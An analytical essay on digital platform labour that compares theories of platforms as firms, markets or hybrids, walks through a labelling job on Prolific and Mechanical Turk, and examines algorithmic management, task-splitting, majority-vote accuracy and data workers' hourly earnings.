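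The best reply from those who see the platform as a hybrid is that "co-opt" mainly describes who owns the assets. Franchisors have long expanded with other people's capital, on premises that other people run, and Williamson's theory already covers them. Stark and Pais can answer by pointing to ratings. A franchisor sends inspectors to its outlets or writes standards into a contract, whereas a platform gets millions of customers to do the inspecting without hiring them or agreeing with them on what to inspect.

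Vallas and Schor (2020), in *What Do Platforms Do?*, reach a similar conclusion by asking where power lies. A hierarchy centralises power, a market disperses it and a network shares it among trusted partners. They call platforms "permissive potentates" because a platform keeps power at the centre but delegates control over much of the work. The owner controls task allocation, prices, data and payment collection, while workers choose their hours and methods and customers judge the results.

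They identify four features that set this regime apart:

- The company profits from connecting people and avoids the cost of owning equipment or employing the workforce.
- Almost anyone can join, work at any time and also work for competitors.
- Customers' ratings and the pressure to earn replace much of the direct supervision.
- Workers are scattered, which puts them in competition with each other and makes collective action harder.

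There is fairly good evidence that platform owners give up some control. Few platform workers have to follow a script, as staff in call centres and fast-food restaurants often do. Wood and colleagues (2018, cited in Vallas and Schor) found that online workers in Africa and Southeast Asia easily got round the software that monitored them. Open entry also produces a very mixed workforce, so the same rules leave workers with different amounts of freedom. Someone with a salaried job can refuse a badly paid task, while someone who depends on the platform for rent may not be able to.

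However, none of this requires a new form. The controlling-versus-enabling model also allows a company to set prices while workers choose and maintain their cars, and it uses only ordinary incentives. Vallas and Schor themselves doubt that the combination will last. Ride-hailing and delivery companies have tried to regain control, especially over hours, and may find that they cannot guarantee quick service without that control. But more control deters workers and strengthens the legal case that they are employees.

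Stark and Vanden Broeck renewed the argument for a distinct form in *Principles of Algorithmic Management* (2024). They deny that algorithms merely combine bureaucracy with the market. A bureaucracy puts people in fixed ranks, each supervised by the one above, whereas software can sort users into new groups from one day to the next. They accept that one company can contain several kinds of organisation. At Amazon, they find factory-style management in the distribution centres, teamwork among specialists in research and algorithmic management on the platforms.

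They also extend co-option far beyond gig work. John Deere's tractors collect metre-by-metre data on soil and crop yields while farmers plant and harvest. The data go to the manufacturer's own platform, which can adjust the next planting. The example shows how widely companies can use co-option, but it weakens the claim that the platform is a distinct form of organisation. John Deere still makes tractors and sells them to farmers. If an established manufacturer can co-opt its customers' activity and remain a manufacturer, co-option may be something that firms do rather than a separate kind of organisation.

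### A firm with its workers outside

Although Aloisi calls the platform a hybrid, he concludes that it does not differ significantly from a firm in its organisation or legal nature. An employment contract lets a company assign tasks, monitor how workers perform them and discipline those who do not comply. He argues that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo keep all three powers and exercise them through software, customer reviews and account closures. But they use commercial contracts instead of employment contracts, so their workers do not get the minimum wage, sick pay or protection against dismissal. He regards this as the latest stage of a long process of outsourcing. Temporary work agencies also stand between a worker and a client, but they accept that the worker has an employer.

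This gives him a strong reply to Vallas and Schor. A company that lets customers judge the work and then acts on their judgement has delegated the checking but kept the power to punish. However, his list of powers leaves out the power to decide when people work, which is where platforms differ most from employers. Uber's surge pricing also helps coordinate the service, which is hard to explain if the contract is only a disguise for employment.

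Dolata and Schrape, in *Platform companies on the internet as a new organizational form*, distinguish two things that are both called a "platform". The platform company is an ordinary organisation with a strategy, managers and staff. The platform is the space it operates, where other people trade or talk under rules that the company writes and can change on its own. On this account, asking whether the whole is a market or a firm makes no sense, because a firm runs a space that may or may not contain a market.

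They also dispute that platforms rely mainly on other people's assets. Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple own data centres, patents and research laboratories, and Amazon employed 1.6 million people in 2021. Even Uber had 29,300 employees that year and spent about a fifth of its revenue on research and development. Airbnb and Netflix ran on Amazon's servers, but under long-term contracts, because no company can arrange its core computing capacity as casually as Uber takes on drivers.

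These figures refute the slogan that platforms own nothing. They are weaker evidence against Stark and Pais, who describe what happens outside the corporate core and treat Amazon's warehouses as an exception. The disagreement also comes partly from the choice of companies. Dolata and Schrape include Netflix and the clothes retailer Zalando, whose business is largely supplying films or goods to customers. Much of that business would not count as a platform under Garcia Calvo and colleagues' definition, so it is poor evidence about how platforms treat outside providers.

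Dolata and Schrape's comparison of Uber with Upwork, a site where freelancers sell their services to third parties, is more useful. They say that ride-hailing drivers and couriers in effect offer their work to the company, which directs them closely and supplies the customers, much as a parcel service does. They therefore consider Uber closer to an ordinary firm than Upwork is. They still call platform companies a new type of enterprise because the companies' rules reach so far into social life, above all on social media, but they consider the internal organisation familiar.

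Dolata and Schrape also reject Casilli and Posada's view that users who leave data behind are working. They see a search or a like as only raw material, and argue that the value comes from the employees who process it. If they are right, platforms co-opt much less labour than Stark and Pais suppose. Their argument is weaker for paid data work, where the client buys the labels themselves.

*The Platform Conjuncture* (Peck and Phillips, 2021) focuses on power over markets. It draws on the French historian Fernand Braudel, who pictured the economy in layers, with everyday life at the bottom, competitive markets above it and an "antimarket" of large, secretive and monopolistic traders at the top. These traders grew rich by linking small local markets across long distances. Amazon similarly stands above the merchants on its site, collects information about all of them and sets the terms on which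 they trade. Each new user makes a platform more valuable to the others, which helps the largest platform stay ahead.

This is a good argument against treating platforms as unprecedented, but it does not show that they are ordinary firms. Peck and Phillips themselves say that the platform is neither hierarchy nor market and differs from the classic network. Stark and Pais use the same monopoly argument to support their claim that platforms are a distinct form. But monopoly cannot define the form. Vallas and Schor point out that ride-hailing and delivery are local services without strong network effects, so a small cooperative might be able to compete. Uber would then be organised as a platform without having a secure monopoly.

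Vertesi and Enriquez (2025) suggest in *The Ghost of Middle Management* that gig companies mix two kinds of firm: the factory, which measures work closely, and the flat company of the 1990s, which cut middle managers and expected staff to organise themselves. On their account, software took over the managers' routine tasks, such as allocating jobs, and workers do the rest unpaid.

They illustrate this with 40 interviews from 2019 with drivers for Uber, Lyft and Amazon Flex, a delivery service whose drivers book blocks of time. One driver spent four or five hours every morning waiting for Amazon to release blocks, and another built spreadsheets to decide when to work. Drivers also trained each other in online groups because they found the companies' videos and tips obvious or useless. In a conventional firm, a manager would handle scheduling and training. But a self-employed taxi driver also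 has to guess when customers will appear and keep accounts, so these interviews cannot show that the drivers are doing a manager's work rather than a small trader's. The drivers also had to improvise to finish a delivery, even though the app could penalise them for doing so, and this contradiction is better evidence for this view.

### Facts that could decide between the views

Reclassifying platform workers as employees offers the clearest test of these views. If the contract only disguises employment, a company that has to employ its drivers will pay more but run the service much as before. If open access is part of how the organisation works, the company will have to limit who logs in and when. Aloisi says several cases show platform work and employee status coexisting comfortably, while Vallas and Schor expect major changes and a possible threat to profits. The number of employed drivers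 matters less than whether they can still start work whenever they like once the company pays for all their waiting time. Uber's British drivers do not yet provide that test because their waiting time is unpaid.

If a platform's features can change separately, it is more likely a mixture than a distinct form. Liftago's bidding system and Uber's temporary fare controls for Californian drivers both favour a mixture, since drivers had a say over the price while the company still ran the service. The case for a distinct form would be stronger if platforms that gave up customer ratings or stopped collecting user data could no longer coordinate work at all. None of these writers reports such an experiment.

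If a platform is an ordinary firm with a temporary legal advantage, it should take on vehicles, premises and staff as it grows and its customers demand more reliable service. Aloisi cites a press report that maturing platforms were doing so. This evidence, together with ride-hailing companies' efforts to control hours, favours the firm view for transport and delivery. The firm view is much less persuasive for sites like Etsy, where the variety of goods depends on thousands of sellers deciding for themselves what to make. Data work could fit the firm view or not, since a client may want a crowd of strangers for one project and a supervised team for the next. Tubaro and colleagues found both arrangements in their fieldwork.

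## Software as a service as the way people are put to work

Under the second criterion in the four-part definition, a platform reaches its workers through software that it rents out over the internet, and they do their tasks inside that software. When Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, presented Mechanical Turk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006, he told the audience that they had heard of software as a service, and that this was "human-as-a-service". Amazon was starting to rent out storage and processing power by the hour or the gigabyte, and it now offered people on similar terms.

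Mechanical Turk has closed, so a job launched today has to go through another service. Prolific is a good substitute. It recruits people for academic surveys and for labelling and judging data for AI, and it publishes instructions for nearly every step.

### One job, from the client's side

Prolific's *Working with Batches* uses an example like a shop sorting 150 product reviews into positive, neutral and negative. Its sample settings are detailed enough to work out the cost of the job.

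The client opens an account, deposits money and uploads the reviews as a spreadsheet, one review to a row. The client then sets up a template that shows the worker the review, a question with three possible answers and a box for explaining the choice. The client also writes a title, an introduction and a list of steps. The software applies the template to every row to produce 150 tasks, then sorts them into groups of five. A worker who accepts the job completes one group.

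The client then sets how many people judge each review (three, in the example), the pay for a group ($3), the expected time (15 minutes) and the time limit (45 minutes). The pay works out at $12 an hour, the rate Prolific recommends, and the minimum it allows is $8. The client can choose workers with more than 300 filters or restrict the job to a saved list of people. According to Prolific's marketing page *The fastest way to train and evaluate AI*, results arrive "in hours, not weeks".

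The client launches the job by pressing a button on the website or having a program send a one-word command. Prolific checks that the account holds enough money and then shows the job to workers. When they have finished, the client downloads the original spreadsheet with the answers in extra columns. A client's program can also approve and reject work, pay bonuses and send messages, but someone has to add money to the account on the website.

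Three people do each of the 30 groups, which makes 90 payments of $3, or $270. Under the rates in Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, a company pays a fee of 42.857 per cent on top, for a total of $385.71, and a university pays 33.3 per cent, for a total of $360. The company's fee is therefore 30 per cent of its total bill.

### The same job, from the worker's side

Most people who sign up to Prolific go on a waiting list. Prolific invites 13 per cent of them, and 55 per cent of those invited pass its entry checks, according to its *Methodological Justification Pack*. About 7 applicants in 100 get in. These are the company's own figures, from a document meant to reassure journals and ethics committees.

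Applicants to Prolific must supply a photo ID, a live video selfie, a mobile number and a PayPal account, all matching the same name or country. Prolific permanently bans anyone whose ID conflicts with the details they gave when joining the waiting list, according to its *Verification and Onboarding Guide*. It puts accounts on hold when people log in while on holiday abroad or through software that disguises their location. Support staff cannot make exceptions. Prolific also screens newcomers for rushing, careless answers and the use of AI. Mechanical Turk had more specific hurdles, since clients could require workers to have passed a particular test.

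Once admitted, the worker sees a list of jobs. Meeting the client's filters does not guarantee a place, because an algorithm gives some eligible people priority. It considers how often they take part and how much of their work clients have accepted, among other things. According to Prolific's *Submissions guide*, the algorithm is meant to balance opportunities between very active and less active workers.

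Accepting the job starts a 45-minute timer. If it runs out, the worker loses access and someone else gets the place. Clients usually don't pay for timed-out work, even when the worker had finished it and only failed to press the final button in time. Timing out does not, however, damage the worker's standing.

Clients may include some questions only to catch workers who are not paying attention. Prolific requires these questions to tell the worker plainly what to do, such as to choose "Strongly disagree", and in a job of five minutes or more the client needs two failures before rejecting the work. Clients on Mechanical Turk had more freedom and often slipped in tasks whose answers they already knew. One client had workers play the code-breaking game Mastermind and found that their results predicted accuracy slightly better than Amazon's approval scores.

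Finally, the client approves the work, and the worker receives the money at once. If the client does nothing for 21 days, the software approves the work. Workers get nothing for rejected work, and Prolific permanently removes those who collect too many rejections. A worker rejected for finishing too quickly can write to the client and, after seven days without a reply, ask Prolific to step in. Prolific reports that clients rejected only 0.5 per cent of submissions in 2025, so for most workers the entry checks matter more than the client's decision.

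### Labour bought like computing capacity

Mechanical Turk began as a way to find the many duplicate product pages in Amazon's shop. Amazon's engineers had failed to write a program that could find them all. Instead of hiring temporary staff, they built a website where people anywhere could compare products and be paid for each one they checked.

*The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015) gives the best-known account of how this changed the relationship between client and worker. A program call is an instruction that makes another program, often on someone else's computer, do something and return the result. A programmer who calls a cloud service does not need to know which machine does the work. Mechanical Turk let programmers order work from people in the same way and get the answers back in the same form. Programmers jokingly called this a "Remote Person Call", a pun on the technical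 term "remote procedure call".

Clients needed a valid credit card to open an account, and they did not hire the workers, train them or buy their computers. They did not have to report a worker's pay to the American tax authorities if it was less than $600 a year. Amazon's terms also let clients refuse payment without giving a reason, which an employer could not do with a day's wages.

The workforce could also grow with the job. An outsourcing company with a fixed team takes about twice as long to process twice as many photographs, but a crowd can finish them in the same time if twice as many people join. A cloud company prepares for such a surge by buying spare machines, whereas a platform relies on people who are waiting for work, usually without pay. The supply of workers is limited, particularly when the client is selective about who takes part. Prolific cites a 2022 comparison by Tang,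 Birrell and Lerner in which a sample that matched the general population took 49 hours to recruit, while the other samples took about two hours.

Contact between clients and workers nearly disappeared. The client saw a worker's ID, a string of letters and numbers, along with the answer and the time it had taken. Dahn Tamir, who ran very large jobs, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the worker had earned. An Amazon vice-president argued that showing so little saved clients decisions and prevented discrimination by race or gender. But clients could still discriminate without seeing names. Irani heard engineers joke that they would ask a question about cricket and block everyone who got it right, to exclude Indians who had given a false location.

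Irani argues that hiding workers behind code and spreadsheets also flattered clients, who could think of themselves as innovators rather than managers of a data factory. The evidence comes from four years of taking part in the industry, three conferences and several formal interviews with executives. Irani also helped run a website for Mechanical Turk workers and was not a neutral observer. The account is strongest on what clients could see, which anyone could check by opening Mechanical Turk, and more speculative on how they felt about it.

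Irani describes an industry panel where the head of a start-up wondered aloud whether the company was a labour business or a SaaS business. An investor answered that SaaS companies received higher valuations and that the investor had hoped to be buying into a technology company. Data-work firms thus have a financial reason to present themselves as software businesses, so their descriptions of themselves are poor evidence of whether they meet the second criterion.

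Labour bought as a service is also easy to discontinue. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and told existing users that the change would not affect them. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that by late August Amazon had announced the closure without giving a specific reason. Amazon's help pages had called the people who did the tasks "Worker customers", and the company closed Mechanical Turk much as it would retire any other product. In many countries, a company that dismissed that many employees would have had to consult them first.

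### The software as manager

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or exclude workers. The term dates from a 2015 study of ride-hailing by Lee and colleagues. A review article, *Algorithmic Management*, describes how Kellogg and colleagues (2020) later divided the practice into directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. On Prolific, software and people share all three tasks.

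| Function | What Prolific's software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Chooses which eligible workers see a job, times them and passes unfinished work to others | The client writes the instructions and sets the pay and filters |
| Evaluating | Runs more than 50 automatic checks, flags very fast work and updates quality scores | The client approves or rejects; staff carry out hundreds of manual reviews a day |
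| Disciplining | Withholds jobs from low-priority workers and asks for new selfies without warning | The client's rejections count towards removal; support staff consider appeals |

Wood (2021) distinguishes three degrees of automation. In a "conditional" system the software prompts a human manager to act, in a "high" one it runs without needing a manager, and in a "full" one no manager can intervene. Prolific combines the first two, since its timer runs on its own but a rejection requires a client. Even its refusal to make exceptions over identity documents falls short of full automation, because the company set that rule for its staff and could change it.

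On Mechanical Turk, the clients did much of the managing. Amazon took no part in approving or rejecting work, so large clients wrote their own programs to decide whom to pay. They kept databases of worker IDs with test results and network addresses, and used them to block some people and favour others. Irani quotes one founder who preferred "setting up incentives" to yelling, which meant cutting or refusing payment for unsatisfactory work. Workers were therefore managed by the separate algorithms of hundreds of clients as well as by the platform's.

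The provider still holds the main record of workers and can lock them out, because the software runs on its computers. On Prolific this record includes the quality score and the history of rejections. Prolific keeps some of its checks secret so that people cannot get round them, which also makes it difficult for a worker to dispute the result. Under the closure notice in Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), Mechanical Turk's users can look up their transactions until 28 January 2027, but the notice does not provide for moving an approval record to another site. Control of these records is the best reason for including SaaS in the definition.

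Ratings can also fail to identify careful workers. Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who read the questions should tend to agree with one statement and disagree with the other. Most pairs showed this pattern among 100 people on Prolific and 100 on Connect, a rival service. In two Mechanical Turk samples, of 400 and 600 people, those who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other in more than 96 per cent of the pairs. Neither attention checks nor recruiting only workers with high reputations solved the problem. Kay studied surveys, not labelling, but clients chose workers for both by the same scores.

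Automatic checks can also hurt honest workers. Prolific offers an optional tool for online surveys that looks for signs of AI use, such as copying, pasting and switching between browser tabs. In testing, 98.7 per cent of its flags were correct. It caught 78.9 per cent of the AI-assisted answers and wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the genuine ones. To judge by these figures, AI had helped with roughly half of the test answers, whereas Prolific puts its use among its own workers below 1 per cent. If 100 answers in 10,000 involved AI, the tool would catch 79 of them and wrongly flag 59 genuine ones. A client who rejected every flagged answer would then be rejecting honest work about four times in ten.

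Research on data work finds that people manage workers alongside the software, especially outside open marketplaces. Miceli and Posada compared three platforms used by workers in Venezuela with an outsourcing company in Argentina. They analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 workers, six managers and eight machine-learning practitioners who had ordered data. Algorithms did most of the supervision on the platforms, while managers did most of it at the outsourcing company. In both settings, workers had to interpret the data as clients instructed, and those who badly needed the money rarely questioned the instructions.

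Tubaro and colleagues found more of a mixture of platforms and human management. One French worker checked a voice assistant for an American company through a Chinese platform, but a contractor in Italy managed the work day to day. The managers they met in Madagascar and Egypt advertised human training and supervision as their advantage over pure marketplaces.

Tubaro (2026) concludes in *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era* that delegation to automated systems is "almost always partial". One of the studies behind this conclusion, by Gutiérrez Crocco, shows that couriers, support staff and customers in Chile repeatedly step in to keep food-delivery platforms running. The evidence on algorithmic management comes mostly from delivery, ride-hailing and warehouses. For data work, a few interview studies and the companies' own documents show that people do some of the managing, but not how much.

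### Companies at the edge of the criterion

Potato is a labelling program that a research group can install on its own computer. Its *Crowdsourcing Guide* describes some features of algorithmic management, including a dashboard that tracks progress, measures how long people take and detects suspicious activity. Potato's makers supply only the tool, while the research group finds the workers, tells them what to do and keeps the records, so the makers are not running a platform. If they sold the same tool as a hosted service, it would be "software as a service", but they would still not be using it "to put users to work".

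A platform does not have to provide the labelling screen. Clients of Prolific can send workers to their own software, as Mechanical Turk's clients could, while the platform finds the workers, shows them the job and passes on the money. A research group could therefore have people from Prolific label its data in Potato, and only Prolific would be a platform.

Amazon's closure of Mechanical Turk shows that software alone does not determine whether something is a platform. Amazon also sells labelling software called SageMaker Ground Truth, and until the site closed, clients could choose the Mechanical Turk crowd as one of its workforces. A client who now uses Ground Truth with its own employees has the same kind of screens and templates as before, but Amazon no longer puts anyone to work for that client.

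Outsourcing firms are harder to classify. Some of the Malagasy companies that Tubaro and colleagues studied use a platform only for its technical facilities, such as image-labelling software, and have their own staff do the work. The company directs the staff, who have no dealings with the platform owner that runs the software. Tubaro and colleagues count such companies as platforms. The companies do not meet the requirement in the paper's introduction that a platform be "running" a SaaS infrastructure, but they fit the description in its conclusion of organisations that "use" powerful software to have people perform fragmented tasks.

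With the looser verb, the criterion would exclude very little, because almost every office now uses rented software to organise its staff. The classification would then depend on the other three criteria. It seems better to ask whether the software manages the work. If it assigns the tasks, times them and scores the results, the company is putting people to work through it, whoever owns the servers. If a supervisor does these things and the staff only draw their boxes in a rented program, the company is an ordinary outsourcing firm. On this test, some of the Malagasy companies would meet the criterion and others would not, and one would have to watch them at work to tell which.

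A client who never sees the interface poses less of a problem. Prolific sells a managed service, in which its own staff select the workers, check the quality and deliver finished data. *Get expert human feedback, fast* describes this as a service for organisations that do not want "the operational complexities". The client no longer uses the software and pays a price negotiated for the project. If the workers still receive their tasks through Prolific's software, the criterion holds, because it concerns the people who are put to work and not the buyer. The managed service does affect the first criterion, because Prolific's staff now make choices that a self-service client would have made. This moves the job towards the firm end of the range without changing much on the worker's screen.

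## Splitting work into tasks that produce data

A shop can have 150 product reviews sorted on Prolific within hours because each review is a separate task with the same three possible answers. The third criterion in the four-part definition is that a platform "taskifies" labour in this way to generate data.

Casilli and Posada attribute the need for small units to the number of parties a platform has to connect. A travel site such as Expedia brings together travellers, hotels, airlines, advertisers and databases of flight times. To coordinate their actions, they all have to describe a room or a booking in the same way. Twitter, another of their examples, had about 3,860 employees and 335 million accounts in 2018. It could add accounts easily because every contribution had a standard form, such as a message of up to 280 characters or a like.

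In paid data work, the advantages are more practical. Suppose a client wants to know which photographs show a dog. Anyone can label a photograph without knowing what other workers have done, so software can give it to whoever is free and reassign it if that person gives up. Several people can label the same photograph, so the client can compare their answers. Most photographs take about the same time to label, so the client can set one price for all of them. Each answer is yes or no, so it fits into one cell of a table, next to the worker's ID and the time taken.

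The client is buying that table, since labelling a photograph produces only a record. An Uber trip also takes a passenger to a destination, and its record is a by-product that Uber can use to improve its software. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, treats taskification and datafication (turning what people do into recorded data) as a pair that characterises all digital labour, from driving to image tagging to social media. The link is much tighter in data work than in driving, because Uber could still sell trips if it stopped analysing old ones, whereas a labelling platform that kept no data would have nothing to sell.

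### Taylor's factory and the platform

Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, wanted managers to break each factory job into steps, time the steps and prescribe the best way to do them. Labelling photographs at a few seconds each looks much the same, but Casilli and Posada argue that the purpose differs. Taylor's managers split work to make the factory simpler to run, since people with different habits and standards all had to contribute to something the company made itself. A platform makes little itself and splits work so that it can subcontract the tasks to a crowd of users instead of another firm.

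Casilli and Posada also say that Taylorism was meant to develop critical skills within a company's workforce, whereas platforms rely on casual workers who are easy to replace. This is doubtful, since critics of Taylor usually complain that he took skill away from workers and gave it to managers.

The labour researcher Moritz Altenried sees more continuity with older forms of work. His article *The platform as factory* (2020) connects crowdwork with wider changes in work, including the return of the piece wage, which pays per unit instead of per hour. His book *The Digital Factory* (2022) uses the term "digital Taylorism" for a mixture of old principles, such as splitting and deskilling work, and new ones, such as automated management. On this view, work outside factory buildings can also be organised like factory work.

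Altenried describes one large difference between factories and platforms in *The Automation of Management and the Multiplication of Labor*. A factory needed its workers to be in the same place at the same time and to behave in much the same way, while a platform can coordinate tens of thousands of people without making them alike. Daniel, a student in Berlin, wrote descriptions of curtains for an online shop between lectures or while his dinner was in the oven. Alexandra, in Romania, started work once her baby was asleep and tried to continue until midnight. Altenried's evidence comes from interviews and his own platform work, so it shows how people's spare time can be used for this work, but not what share of the work people do this way.

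This contrast is better than the one between splitting work inside a firm and splitting it to send out, because early industrial capitalists also sent work to women at home, as Altenried notes, and many data workers today are employees. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, about four in five respondents were employees. One of them, who checked facts all day with five minutes for each task, felt like "a factory worker for knowledge", and her job fits Taylor's model fairly well.

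Payment by the task also shifts the cost of idle time from the employer to the worker. A factory owner who pays by the day loses money whenever a worker is idle, and so has a reason to keep tasks close together. Because a client who pays by the task has no such loss, the platform can cut work into very small pieces without ensuring that each worker gets a steady supply of them.

In *Mapping the Social Relations of Labor in Contemporary Algorithmic Society*, a review of Altenried's book, Downey (2024) calls the factory metaphor the book's main limitation. Managers may want complete control over each small unit of output, but many of these jobs require judgement and cultural knowledge. The Philippines became a centre for moderating social media partly because its workers speak English and know North American culture. Downey suggests that comparing the work to an office would serve equally well,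 since managers also applied Taylor's methods to typists and filing clerks. The office seems a closer comparison for data work, because clerks also produced records.

Downey's point matters for the third criterion. Workers may not be interchangeable, because people with different backgrounds could answer the same question differently, even when they all see the same screen. Many workers also know more than the task requires. About 70 per cent of the respondents in *Data Work in Egypt* had at least a bachelor's degree, and one worker in its focus groups wondered whether to stop mentioning an engineering degree to get more tasks.

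### One hundred thousand photographs

Suppose a client wants 100,000 photographs labelled "dog" or "no dog". Five people label each photograph for 2 cents a judgement, and the client keeps the majority answer. The 500,000 judgements cost $10,000 in pay, before the platform's fee.

Suppose each worker is right 80 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, so that one person's mistake on a photograph does not make the next person's more likely. With three votes, the majority is right if all three workers are right or if exactly one is wrong, which can happen in three ways:

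0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

With five votes, the majority can survive one or two mistakes:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

| Votes per photograph | Accuracy | Wrong labels | Total pay | Cost of each further correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20,000 | $2,000 | |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10,400 | $6,000 | 42 cents |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5,792 | $10,000 | 87 cents |
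| 7 | 96.7% | 3,334 | $14,000 | $1.63 |

Each additional pair of votes costs the same as the last but corrects fewer labels. Because the software has kept every vote, the client can improve the data more cheaply by sending only the photographs with three-to-two votes to a more careful checker. About 25,600 photographs will have such votes, and the majority will be wrong on one in five of them. They account for 5,120 of the 5,792 errors.

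The client can also save money by stopping as soon as three workers agree, since any remaining votes could not change the result. This takes 3.63 votes on average and reduces the bill to about $7,270. Both methods depend on recording each answer separately. Software can also use the same votes against workers by lowering the score of anyone who often disagrees with the majority.

A worker who takes 30 seconds over each photograph makes 120 judgements in an hour and earns $2.40. If the worker spends a third of the hour searching for tasks and taking unpaid tests, they make only 80 judgements and earn $1.60. To pay $12 for each hour of labelling, the rate Prolific recommends, the client would have to offer 10 cents a judgement, and the job would cost $50,000.

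### Where majority voting fails

The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that workers' errors are independent. Suppose one photograph in ten fools everybody, perhaps because it shows a wolf or a very realistic toy. If each worker is right on eight-ninths of the others, each is still right on 80 per cent of all photographs. Five votes now give an accuracy of 89.0 per cent instead of 94.2, and no number of votes can raise it above 90. The client cannot find these errors by looking for close votes, because all five workers agree on the wrong answer.

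Like photographs, unclear instructions can lead workers to make the same errors, and workers who secretly use the same AI model will tend to copy its mistakes. Paying only those who agree with the majority makes the problem worse, because a worker then earns the most by guessing what the others will say.

Majority voting does not help when images are ambiguous. If a photograph is so blurred that workers can only guess, each is right half the time, and so is the majority of five. If most workers are inclined to guess wrongly, voting lowers accuracy. When each worker is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of five is right only 32 per cent of the time.

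Sometimes no label is correct for everyone. Two readers can disagree about whether a comment is insulting because they have had different experiences, without either being mistaken. If the vote is three to two, a client who keeps only the winning label loses the information that people disagreed.

Clients often try to settle such disagreements in advance. Those that Miceli and Posada studied imposed their own categories instead of seeking the "wisdom of crowds", which requires a diverse group of people to judge independently. Five workers who follow the same rule will agree more often, but their agreement shows mainly that they understood the rule. This is fine if a shop wants its stock sorted by its own categories, but it is a serious flaw if the data are supposed to show what people find offensive.

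Writing rules for strangers is also hard work, and the price of a task does not reflect it. A fact-checker in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused three-quarters of the unusable work. That is one person's estimate, but 83 per cent of respondents said they received tasks without adequate training at least once a month.

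### Pay by the task and pay by the hour

Workers paid per task cannot tell from the price alone how much they will earn in an hour. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) measured hourly earnings with a browser plug-in that 2,676 workers had chosen to install. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the plug-in logged when these workers accepted, submitted or gave up 3.8 million tasks.

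Hourly pay was difficult to calculate from these times. Workers often accepted several tasks at once to stop others from taking them, which made each task look longer than it was. They also spent time between tasks looking for the next one. Hara and colleagues therefore calculated pay in three ways. The median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, and about 4 per cent averaged more than the American minimum wage of $7.25.

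Much of the gap between the advertised price and actual earnings came from unpaid time. Workers searched for tasks, abandoned some and had others rejected. When Hara and colleagues counted gaps of up to a minute between tasks as working time, median pay for a stretch of work fell from $3.18 an hour to $1.77. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but low-paying clients posted far more work. The plug-in was designed to show each task's hourly rate, so the people who used it may have chosen better-paid tasks than other workers did.

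Later surveys rely on what workers remember, and they cover different countries and kinds of work.

| Workers | Method | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 2,676 on Mechanical Turk, 2014–17 | Log of tasks | Median about $2 |
| 3,500 in 75 countries, published 2018 | Survey on five platforms | Average $4.43, or $3.31 with unpaid time |
| More than 600 in Egypt, 2024 | Survey on Microworkers and Clickworker | Average $1.22 |
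| 160 in the United States, 2025 | Survey through a union and social media | Median $15 |

The 2018 figures come from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Gizmodo reported that the average in Africa was $1.33, close to the Egyptian figure six years later. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites another survey, from 2022, in which workers in the Global South spent 22.7 hours a week on a platform and received no pay for 7.8 of them, so the unpaid third in the invented example is realistic.

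Egyptian workers also had to wait for their money. One said that earnings from Microsoft's UHRS platform stayed with Clickworker for 39 days before moving to PayPal, and reached a bank card only at the start of the next month. Some workers may never get paid. In *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025), half of those who answered said they received payment only sometimes or infrequently. Mushro surveyed just 30 people in Latin America and has links to a data-annotation company, so this result suggests a problem but can't establish how large it is.

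The American median of $15 is much higher, but it covers paid hours only. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent were paid for such time. A worker who earned the median wage for the median 29 paid hours and waited another eight hours unpaid would average $11.76 an hour. The sample may also lean towards dissatisfied workers, because a union helped to recruit respondents.

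An hourly wage can work like a piece rate when workers are paid for the estimated time of a task, however long it takes them. A rater employed by Telus, which supplies data workers to Google, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. A worker who took ten minutes would be paid for five. Workers who take longer to be careful therefore earn less per hour.

Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates platforms on their treatment of workers, found evidence at only four of 16 platforms that most workers earned at least the local minimum wage. Mechanical Turk, Microworkers, Clickworker and Appen were not among them. Fairwork gives a point only when it finds clear evidence, so platforms without the point may still meet this standard. The low number suggests that few platforms monitor hourly pay or are willing to provide evidence of it.

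### Work that takes hours

AI developers now need fewer simple labels, partly because models can produce many of them. Mushro describes a shift in 2025 towards smaller, better datasets, which left annotators with fewer low-skilled tasks. Platforms reserve the better-paid tasks for people with credentials or company connections, so not everyone who used to label photographs can get them.

Much of the newer work consists of judging what a model has written. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how laboratories set their models' values, quotes Anthropic as saying that its data workers choose the best of several outputs, rate outputs against criteria, and try to provoke a model into revealing safety problems. In an early Anthropic project, more than 70 per cent of the workers had an undergraduate or master's degree, although the company had found many of them on Mechanical Turk.

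Comparing outputs can be divided into tasks as small and uniform as labelling photographs, even when the workers are carefully selected. For *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), researchers hired freelancers who had earned more than $50,000 on Upwork and had experience of annotating data. Each had a ten-minute interview and then had to get nine out of ten test tasks right. Those who passed read a short text and chose which of two systems' outputs better captured its meaning. They received $5 for 40 comparisons, which were estimated to take half an hour at most. That works out at 12.5 cents per comparison, for an average of up to 45 seconds' work.

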